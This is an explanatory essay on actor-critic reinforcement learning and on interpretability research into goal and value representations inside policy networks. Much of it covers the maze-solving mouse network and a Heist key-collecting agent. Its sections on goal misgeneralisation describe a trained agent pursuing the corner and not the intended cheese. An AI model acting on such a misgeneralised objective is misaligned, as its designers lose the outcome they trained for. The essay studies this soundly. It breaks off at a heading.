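# Goal and Value Representations Inside Policy Networks, and Whether the Policy Alone Has Desires

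## How actors and critics work, and the claim that the policy alone has desires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many agents have two parts during training. The policy, or actor, maps the agent's observations to action probabilities. The critic estimates future reward, and the training procedure uses that estimate to evaluate the policy's actions. After training, engineers often discard the critic and keep the policy.

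Researchers have looked inside trained policies and found activity that tracks where a goal is, which moves the agent will make several steps from now, and how well things are going. In some cases, editing this activity changes what the agent does. These findings bear on the question of which part of such an agent, if any, has something close to a desire. The policy-only claim is that a trained agent's desire-like states are in its policy, and that the critic only helped train the policy. "Desire-like state" is used loosely here to mean an internal state that does enough of what desires do to be a candidate for one, whatever theory of desire turns out to be right.

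Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Minimal agency may fall well short of having desires, but it is enough to make it reasonable to ask whether software has them.

### Reward, return and value

A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard or a robot's place in a room. An action is anything the agent can choose to do in that state. After each action the state changes, and the agent's designers arrange for a number, called the reward, to record how good the result was. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's way of communicating what the agent should achieve.

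The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the episode ends, an episode being one game or one attempt at a task. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81.

The value of a state is the average return the agent will get from there if it keeps following its current policy. A square next to a prize therefore has a low value for an agent whose policy is to walk away from the prize, and the value rises as the policy improves, even though the square hasn't changed.

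Haas uses coffee as an example to distinguish reward from value. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because, under a sensible policy, it leads to the coffee. An agent can therefore act well in states where it receives no reward, as long as some part of its training system (the critic, in an actor-critic agent) has learned what those states lead to.

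### One update, step by step

Actors and critics come in two common layouts, both of which Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe. The two can be separate networks with separate weights. Or they can share a trunk, a stack of layers that turns the raw observation into features, and then split into two heads. The policy head puts out action probabilities and the value head puts out one number, the estimate of value. Training goes through the same cycle in either layout:

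1. The agent acts for a while under its current policy. The training program records each state, the action taken, the probability the policy gave that action, and the reward.
2. The critic computes a value estimate for each recorded state.
3. The program works out the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic's estimate.
4. The program changes the policy's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. It also changes the critic's weights to bring the estimates closer to what happened.

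In the simplest case the advantage is the return minus the estimate, A = G − V(s), where G is the return that followed and V(s) is the critic's number for state s. The change to the policy then follows the policy-gradient formula. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form:

gradient = average over the batch of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

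Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to action a in state s. The symbol ∇ denotes the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. Multiplying by A makes the change larger when the result was further from the critic's estimate, and reverses it when the result was worse than the estimate.

Often the recording stops before the episode does. The critic's estimate for the last recorded state then stands in for the rewards nobody has seen yet. The same device works over a single step:

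δ = reward + γV(next state) − V(state)

Suppose the estimates are 0.6 before a move and 0.9 after it, the move earns no reward, and γ is 0.9. Then δ is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.21, and the move gets credit for improving the agent's prospects. Haas explains the idea with weather forecasts. Someone who on Monday puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent, and on Tuesday at 60, can correct Monday's forecast without waiting for Saturday. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantage as a sum of these one-step differences, weighting later ones less.

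So the calculation can use the critic twice, as the baseline that an action's measured outcome has to exceed and as part of that outcome.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues built on this base. It deals with a practical problem. Collecting experience is expensive, so engineers would like to take several steps on the same batch, but repeated steps with the plain formula often change the policy so much that they wreck it. PPO compares the policy's new probability for an action with the old one that the program recorded:

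ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

objective = min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.2. At that setting, making an action with a positive advantage more likely stops increasing the objective once the action's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so changes that lower it still count in full.

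On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor any other penalty averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but doesn't stop the ratio from overshooting.

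The critic has its own loss, the squared difference between its estimate and a target computed from the recorded rewards. If the policy and critic share a trunk, the program adds this loss to the policy's objective, usually along with a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, and trains both parts together. The trunk's weights are therefore shaped by both the policy's objective and the critic's loss.

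### Two actions, with numbers

In a simple example, an agent chooses left or right once, and then the episode ends. Its policy consists of one adjustable score per action. Both scores start at 0, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities of 0.5 each. The critic's estimate of the return from this state is 0.6. The agent goes right and gets a reward of 1.0. Because this is the only reward, the return is also 1.0, and the advantage is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

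For a softmax policy at these probabilities, the gradient of the log-probability of "right" is +0.5 for the score of "right" and −0.5 for the score of "left". Multiplying these by 0.4 and taking a step of size 1 changes the scores to 0.2 and −0.2. A step that size is much too big for a real network, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The probability of going right is now 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60.

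The critic learns from the same event. Its squared error was 0.16, and a gradient step of size 0.05 moves its estimate from 0.60 to 0.64. If the agent goes right and gets 1.0 again, the advantage will be only 0.36. If the estimate reached 1.0, the advantage for the same reward would be zero, and the policy would not change.

A reward of 0.3 on that first try would have given an advantage of −0.3, and the same step would have cut the probability of going right to about 0.43, even though the reward was positive. Whether a reward strengthens or weakens an action depends on the critic's estimate.

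The example also shows that PPO's clip doesn't strictly limit the ratio. After one step the ratio is 0.599 / 0.5, just under 1.2, so with ε at 0.2 the clip has no effect yet. A second step on the same record uses the full gradient and raises the probability to about 0.69, a ratio of 1.37. The gradient for this record falls to zero only after the ratio has passed 1.2.

Now go back to the policy after its first step, freeze it, and delete the critic. When the agent next comes to this state, the program takes the two scores, computes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and draws an action. The critic's 0.64 was never an input to that calculation. Every probability is the same as before to the last digit, and with the same random draws the agent takes the same actions. In an agent with a shared trunk, the engineer deletes only the value head, because the policy needs the trunk, and the trunk keeps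 whatever the critic's loss did to its weights. What the agent does lose is the means of further training by this method, since without an estimate of value there is no advantage to compute. (Some other agents consult value estimates at the moment of choice, and deleting the critic from one of those would change its behaviour.)

The frozen agent also runs without the reward signal. Turner (2022) emphasises this for PPO and related algorithms in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a human presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a can, Turner argues, this strengthens the computations that got the trash there, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. He does not expect the agent to care primarily about the button. Turner's argument is about reward, but the policy-only claim applies similar reasoning to the critic. On this claim, the critic shaped the policy, and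 the policy is the place to look for anything like a desire.

### Probes, patches and steering vectors

Looking inside a policy network means examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing one input. Working through a small network by hand shows what the usual methods can establish.

A robot stands in the middle of a corridor with a charger at one end. Its policy takes one input, +1 if the charger is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. Two hidden units each copy the input. The policy doubles the activation of one, the wired unit, and uses the result as its score for going right over going left. The other, the idle unit, has an outgoing weight of zero. The robot goes right with probability 0.88 when the charger is on the right (a score of 2) and 0.12 when it is on the left (a score of −2).

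A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. The usual linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe trained on the wired unit predicts the charger's side correctly every time. A probe trained on the idle unit does just as well, although nothing the robot does depends on that unit.

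Activation patching distinguishes the two units using three runs. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, illustrates them with a language model. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", changing that activation alone was enough to affect which city the model names.

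We record both of the robot's units with the charger on the right, when each is at +1. We then move the charger to the left, so that each is at −1, and overwrite the wired unit with the recorded +1. The probability of going right rises from 0.12 to 0.88, and the robot heads away from its charger. If we overwrite the idle unit instead, the probability stays at 0.12.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. A researcher looking for a goal signal therefore wants two scenes that match in everything except where the goal is. Patching will not reveal parts of the network that would respond the same way to both scenes, however important they are to the task.

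A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push behaviour in one direction. They often compute it by averaging the activations over inputs of one kind and subtracting the average over inputs of another. For the robot, "charger on the right" minus "charger on the left" is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). Adding half of this vector while the charger is on the left brings both units to 0, and the robot picks a side at random. Adding all of it brings them to 1, and the robot goes right with probability 0.88, as it does when the charger is on the right. Adding it twice brings them to 3, a value no real corridor would produce, and the robot goes right more than 99 times in 100.

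The vector changes both units by the same amount, but only the change to the wired unit has any effect. Successful steering shows that something in the vector matters, but not which part. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a steering vector may alter several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They also warn that a direction that works for one task or model may fail on another. They advise treating steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism.

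### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's activations, and used if the network's output depends on it. Researchers confused the two often enough that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed what people had inferred from good probe scores and concluded that some of those inferences had much better support than others.

Barez and colleagues list several ways in which a probe can succeed without having found anything the network relies on. The probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property. If the charger was always under a lamp, a probe for chargers might be detecting lamps. Later layers may not use the information, as with the idle unit. And a probe with enough capacity can score well by fitting noise. A standard check for this last problem is to retrain the probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well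 on those, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

Even a model's output can contain information that doesn't affect its choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The model's score for answer 0 is always 0, and its score for answer 1 is the correct answer minus 2, so either −2 or −1. The correct answer can always be worked out from the second score, but the model picks the answer with the higher score, so it picks 0 every time. Many policies instead draw actions at random according to their probabilities. A policy that did so with these scores would choose 1 about 12 per cent of the time when the correct answer is 0 and 27 per cent when it is 1, so its behaviour would depend on the information. Whether a policy uses a quantity can therefore depend on how the program picks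 actions from its output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the mismatch between decodability and causality in both directions in a trained network. They further trained a 12-layer image model to count up to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes, then compared probes with patches at every layer. In the final layers, a probe on the activations for a single object could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer.

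The middle layers showed the reverse. A probe on a single object's activations read the total poorly, but when Huang and Chang copied those activations from an image with two objects into the run for an image with one, at the position of the object that appeared in both, the network's answer changed from one to two. A researcher using only a probe would have dismissed the activations that affected the answer and chosen ones that had no effect. The evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, and with three or four objects the copying often failed to restore the full count. It is still enough to show that activations can have a good probe score without a causal role, or a causal role without a good probe score.

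Patching can also mislead, particularly when a patch has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda work through two toy circuits, which are easy to rebuild in the corridor. In the first, the robot goes right if either of its two units signals "right". When the charger is on the right, overwriting one unit with its "left" value changes nothing because the other unit still signals "right", and a careless reader would conclude that neither unit matters. Yet patching one "right" value into a run with the charger on the left does send the robot right. In the second circuit, the robot goes right only if both units signal "right", and the results are reversed. Overwriting either unit with "left" now changes what the robot does, while patching in a single "right" does not. The first kind of patch tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour and the second whether it is sufficient, and neither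 result implies the other.

Real networks have this sort of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models, which take over part of a task when a researcher disables the component that normally does it. In one case the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. Amnesic probing, which erases information along a probe's direction, has the same problem. In the original robot, wiping the idle unit changes nothing, even though the charger's side guides the robot through the wired unit.

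Barez and colleagues accordingly recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses, which patching or steering can then test.

### The argument for the policy-only claim

The case for locating an agent's desire-like states in its policy has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Desire-like states are those that guide action at run time, that is, while the agent is acting, whatever went on while it was learning.
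2. In a deployed agent, only the policy runs.
3. Policies contain representations of goals or of value that guide action.
4. So the agent's desire-like states are in its policy.

If premises 1 and 2 are both true, a deployed agent has no desire-like states outside its policy, but it may have none inside it either. Premise 3 adds the claim that the policy contains some.

Premise 1 is a claim about what desires are, so the arguments that bear on it are philosophical, and no experiment on a network can establish it. Action-based theories of desire support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these theories as tying desire to a disposition to act or to the function of producing action. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* defends a rival view that ties desire to reward and to the learning signals that reward produces.

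Premise 2 holds for some agents and not for others, depending on how they are built. The evidence comes from the code that selects actions and from the deletion test, which checks whether removing the critic changes any action probability. Removing it changes none in the two-action agent above. Tan's own example of an actor-critic agent, which balances a pole on a moving cart, uses the critic's estimates to choose actions, so removing the critic would change its action probabilities. Whether an agent keeps learning after deployment also matters, because its critic may then keep running too.

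Premise 3 needs to be tested with experiments on trained policies. A probe can identify an activation as a candidate goal signal or value estimate, and patching or steering can show whether it guides action, but neither method alone shows what the activation represents. The corridor robot's wired unit guides its movements, but patching it doesn't show whether it represents a goal or only a charger's location. Answering that takes further experiments, for instance in scenes where the robot's goal is somewhere other than the charger, and some argument about what makes a state a representation of a goal.

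Showing that a state in the policy guides action does not establish that the state is desire-like, because beliefs and habits guide action too. If the actor and critic share a trunk, the claim also needs a criterion for what counts as "in the policy", because the trunk's activations feed both heads during training and serve the policy alone only after an engineer removes the critic head.

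## Steerable goal signals in maze-solving networks

The argument for the policy-only claim works only if trained policies contain representations of goals or value that guide action. Some of the first detailed evidence came from a simulated mouse in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activations halfway through the mouse's network that track the position of a piece of cheese. They could often send the mouse somewhere else by editing those activations.

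### A mouse that learned to head for the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had already trained the network with PPO on randomly generated mazes. The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes, but in others it passes the turning to the cheese and continues towards the top-right corner.

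Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In an unfamiliar setting the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it acts as though it were pursuing something else. (A mouse that got stuck against a wall would be showing a failure of capability.) To make "acts as though" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in an episode:

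p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible objectives R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible policies d

Here η is the prior probability of each objective or policy. A device is a policy that need not aim at anything. A policy misgeneralises if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average. Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid world. One policy reliably went to the place where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for a better explanation, was 14.1 for the agent account and 30 for the device account. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The device account fitted this policy better, with a score of 69 against 72 for the agent account.

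The definition covers only behaviour, so a policy could meet it without any internal representation of a goal. Finding out whether this policy had one required examining the network.

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze-solving networks, each with the cheese placed somewhere in the top-right n × n squares for a different n. With n = 1, the cheese was always in the corner square, and the network learned to go there whether or not the cheese was there. Networks trained with larger regions were more likely to steer the mouse to cheese in other parts of the maze, although the cheese's position relative to the corner still mattered unless the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n = 5 network, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

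That network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters at every position. Its input is a 64 × 64 colour picture of the whole maze. It has no memory of earlier moves, and it outputs probabilities for five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put).

### What predicts the choice

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which one it was heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes, then excluded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the region where it appeared during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

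They then tried to predict the outcome with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Three features had stable effects:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A larger value of any of the three features made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. Together, the features predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time on mazes held out from the fitting. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the features removed a little over a third of the errors. Some errors would remain even with perfect knowledge of the network, because the policy draws its actions at random.

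Mini and colleagues conclude that the goal the mouse pursues depends on its surroundings. They also draw a stronger conclusion from the third feature. An agent that simply discounted future reward would value cheese n steps away at 10γⁿ, regardless of the straight-line distance to it. If that distance still affects the mouse's behavior, the mouse is responding partly to how close the cheese looks.

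The evidence for that stronger conclusion is weak. Dropping the distance from cheese to corner cuts the accuracy to 75.9 per cent, but dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square cuts it only to 81.7. This distance is closely correlated with the step count (0.886), so either can largely replace the other in the regression. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Across thirteen networks with n from 3 to 15, the coefficients for the other two features always had the expected sign, but the coefficient for the straight-line distance was zero in three networks and positive in another. Editing mazes by hand gave clearer evidence that the step count matters. Lengthening the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards it.

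### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The signals are in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer's activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 numbers. In channel 55, the positive activations are at the cheese's location and move with it. Grietzer found this channel while looking through those that changed most when the cheese was removed from the image. Setting the channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese.

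By visual inspection, the team identified eleven channels, out of 128, that behave this way. A large positive activation in channel 88 steers the mouse much as one in channel 55 does, but channel 42 has a strong effect only in certain parts of the maze.

At this depth the network has not yet combined information from opposite ends of the maze, because each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the image. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect about 100 of a channel's 256 activations. Much of the computation that turns the cheese's position into a route must therefore happen in later layers. The channels also belong to a trunk that the policy shares with the network's value head.

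### Swapping activations between mazes

The eleven channels look right to a human observer but might still have no effect on behaviour, so Mini and colleagues tested them with resampling, a form of activation patching. They ran the network on one maze but overwrote the eleven channels with their values from another randomly generated maze with different walls.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in maze B, the mouse in maze A should act as though the cheese were in that place.

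Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed, and in 11 per cent when they matched. Even moving the real cheese would not always change the action, because the best turning may stay the same and the mouse often ignores cheese that is far from the corner, so 40 per cent is a larger effect than it may seem. In Mini and colleagues' examples, activations from a maze with the cheese near the corner drew the mouse to that spot, while activations from a maze with the cheese far from it usually left the mouse heading for the corner. The 11 per cent is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it suggests that the channels carry some information besides the position of the cheese.

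A control experiment used eleven other randomly chosen channels. This time the team measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. The numbers are much smaller because the average includes squares where the swap makes no difference.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
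| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position was allowed to vary. But even when its position was the same, they disturbed behaviour more than the other channels did. Mini and colleagues admit that a pure cheese-position signal would give somewhat stronger results, and suggest they may have selected channels with an unusually strong influence on the output in general.

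### Moving the target by hand

A swap replaces thousands of activations with values from another real maze. Mini and colleagues also tried changing just one. They chose a part of the maze, set the channel 55 activation at the corresponding grid position to +5.5, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to that part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. Sometimes it didn't, just as it sometimes doesn't go to the cheese.

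To measure the effect they used the normalised path probability. In these mazes there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. For a path of t steps,

path probability = (π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_t | s_t))^(1/t)

The score for a path is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the correct action at each step, so a long path does not score lower merely for being long. The researchers removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

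This small difference compounds over several steps. If these probabilities held at every step of a ten-step path, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1.3 per cent of the time with the one-channel edit and 2.6 per cent with the eleven-channel edit. The success rates could be higher, because a mouse that hesitates or takes a wrong turning and comes back may still arrive.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. But the team chose the sizes of the edits for their effect, not to match the channels' values in ordinary mazes. Such an artificial pattern could steer less well than real cheese even if the eleven channels were the whole mechanism, so the shortfall suggests other mechanisms but doesn't establish that they exist.

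Targets off the route from the start to the top-right corner were harder to reach. When the team edited the seven most effective channels, the average probability was about 0.9 for squares on that route but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. The edit still raised the probability at every distance. It seems to have competed with the network's tendency to head for the corner without removing that tendency.

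### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The hand edits choose a place for the mouse to go. The team also built two steering vectors meant to change how strongly it heads for the cheese or the corner. Write act(scene) for all 32,768 activations at the same layer. The cheese vector is

cheese vector = act(maze with cheese, mouse at start) − act(same maze without cheese, mouse at start)

and the edited activations at any later moment are

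act(current scene) + α × cheese vector

where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it. At the starting square, subtraction is trivial: it gives exactly the activations that the maze would produce without cheese. But the team computed the vector once, with the mouse at the start, and then subtracted it at every other square too, where the algebra no longer guarantees anything.

Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made its movements incoherent, so not every disturbance of that size has the same effect. With the vector subtracted, the mouse often moved just as it does when the cheese is hidden, which is relevant to whether the subtraction changes a desire or a belief.

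Adding the cheese vector had no effect on the probability of turning towards the cheese.

The top-right vector came from an observation of Grietzer's. Some mazes have a corridor leading right up to the extreme top-right corner, while in others the highest reachable square is some way short of it. The mouse is more strongly drawn towards the corner when the corridor exists. Turner, who supervised the project, took a maze without such a corridor, opened one, and compared the activations:

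top-right vector = act(maze with a path to the corner, mouse at start) − act(original maze, mouse at start)

(The main text of the paper prints the two terms in the opposite order. Its appendix and Turner's own account both give the order shown here, and with this order it makes sense that adding the vector attracts the mouse to the corner.)

Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, including in mazes where it had previously settled in a dead end nearby, but subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there. This asymmetry was the reverse of the one for the cheese vector.

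Nobody has a tested explanation for either asymmetry. One guess about the cheese vector is that the network already registers the cheese fully, so more of the same signal makes no difference. The mouse failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with decision squares, so the probability of turning towards it still had plenty of room to rise. Apparently, the weakness of this signal is not what holds the mouse back in those mazes. Turner writes that he wishes he knew why subtracting the top-right vector fails.

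The size of α mattered less than one might expect. In one maze that Turner examined, adding half the top-right vector had a slight effect, and adding the full vector had a strong one. Adding five or ten times the vector had little further effect, but at twenty times the mouse began moving down and left. The vector usually had less effect in smaller mazes, whatever its strength.

A cheese vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The top-right vector transferred more widely, but one computed in a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one, which is consistent with the vector partly encoding a position in the image. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

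Turner checked whether the cheese vector was specific to the n = 5 network by trying it on the other fourteen. It worked on nearly all of them. The result was ambiguous for n = 2 because that mouse rarely goes for the cheese, and the n = 1 mouse had no cheese-seeking to remove.

### Several goals, or one complicated one

Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing multiple goals that depend on context. This description draws on shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Turner proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines a shard as an influence on decisions that reinforcement has formed and particular contexts activate. Its example is a person whose reward system responds when a friend smiles. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, become more likely in similar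 situations. Over time the person develops a shard that favours friendship and is active mostly when friends are around or in mind.

In training, the mouse was rewarded only for reaching cheese near the corner. On the shard account, this produced at least two influences, one favouring moves towards the cheese and the other towards the corner. Each is stronger in scenes that resemble those where reinforcement occurred. The regression fits this account well, since the mouse turns towards the cheese more often when the cheese is near the decision square and near the corner.

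The training set-up gives another argument against a single misgeneralised goal. In the n = 1 network, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn exactly the same reward, so training can't favour either. With n = 5, the two goals earn different rewards during training, because the cheese may be on any free square in the top-right region and the mouse earns nothing until it finds it. If training simply selected whichever goal earned the most reward, the n = 5 mouse should have become a consistent cheese-seeker, but it still heads for the corner in many mazes when the cheese is elsewhere.

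A single, unchanging objective could also explain most of this behavior. Suppose the mouse gets some value from being near the corner at each step and a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts future value, and ignores the fact that the cheese ends the episode. It would still prefer cheese that was few steps away and near the corner. This objective doesn't explain the effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, but the evidence for that effect is the weakest. The steering results don't settle the matter either, because two vectors with separate effects are what we would expect from either two shards or two terms in one objective. The team doubted that such a simple objective would survive detailed testing, but left the question open.

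Part of the difficulty is that "shard" has no precise definition, so almost any behaviour that varies with context can count as the work of several shards. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a follow-up on the same maze network, was an attempt to move towards a mechanistic definition.

More recent behavioural work suggests that the two descriptions may be compatible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve learned one target, and the rest learned one target and then another. Each agent then faced mazes containing two objects, with 276 pairings in all and 100 episodes for each. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the choices as

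P(reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B and B over C with probability 0.73 each, and A over C with probability 0.88. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between new objects.

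The scores also depended on an agent's history. Features of the first target kept some of their value after training on the second, even when the second target didn't share them. When the two targets shared a feature, the second target's other feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. This is roughly what shard theory predicts, with early reinforcement leaving influences that later training builds on. Yet together the influences produce something close to a single ranking. Because each score averages over many maze layouts, the ranking doesn't show whether distance would change an agent's choice in a particular maze, as it does for the mouse. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, so their results don't show how the networks store these preferences.

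### A game with three keys and a gem

In 2026, researchers applied similar methods to an agent that has to pursue several kinds of object in turn, while the mouse has only one to find. The agent plays Heist, which, like the maze, comes from the Procgen collection of randomly generated games. It collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open matching locks and reach a gem. The researchers trained a smaller version of the mouse's network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, using PPO for about 800 million steps.

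In the first experiment, the agent followed the same route through a T-shaped maze with a different item at the end each time: the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. The same channels were active for all four items, at different levels, rather than a separate channel for each. As the agent moved, the activity for different items rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

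If the level of activity marks the target, shifting the level should change the target. The researchers built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one item in each arm, so the agent could go directly to any of them. It went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. They then added the same number to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer. With a shift of +4.8, the agent went to the green key 94 per cent of the time. Negative shifts steered it to the red key at most 52 per cent of the time, with a shift of −5.8. The agent could still navigate the maze. Steering vectors like those of Mini and colleagues gave much poorer control in this game.

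The researchers base their proposed explanation on regions of strongly negative activation that cover parts of the maze the agent has yet to visit. When the agent collects an item, the activations around it jump to near zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number everywhere would therefore make the blue-key stage look like a later one, in which the green key comes next. The researchers do not have a good explanation for why lowering the activations favours the red key.

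To test the idea, they set the activations in chosen regions to zero, the level they normally reach once the agent has finished with a region. They left the maze unchanged, with every path open. In the cross maze, the agent avoided the zeroed regions and went to the remaining arm in every trial. It still avoided the zeroed arms when the items were shuffled. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior. The altered signal therefore seems to mark places to go, regardless of which item is there.

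The researchers also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the current target item and the direction the agent should move.

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
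| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

They take this to mean that the network first identifies the target and then works out where to go. The target result fits this reading. The direction result fits less well, because direction can already be predicted from the third convolutional layer almost as well as from any later one. Prediction accuracy also falls to chance at the last layer, which is odd because the network's action probabilities come out of its final layers.

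Because the keys come in a fixed order, the current target always matches the agent's progress in ordinary play. A probe for "the green key is next" could therefore equally be detecting "the blue key is gone". The uniform shift is ambiguous in the same way. It may make the network behave as if it were at a later stage, which would send the agent to the green key even if no activation represented it as a target.

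The edits to a single position deserve less weight than the rest. Setting one position in one channel to different ranges of values drew the agent towards different items, but most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. These edits show how the trained weights respond to extreme inputs, which may have little to do with how the agent picks a target in an ordinary game. The uniform shifts also push the whole layer into unusual states. Setting a region to zero is better evidence because zero is well within the normal range.

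All these findings come from one small network, and mostly from one saved copy of it. Copies saved at other points in training also had the negative regions, but the roles of particular channels differed.

### An agent that resisted steering

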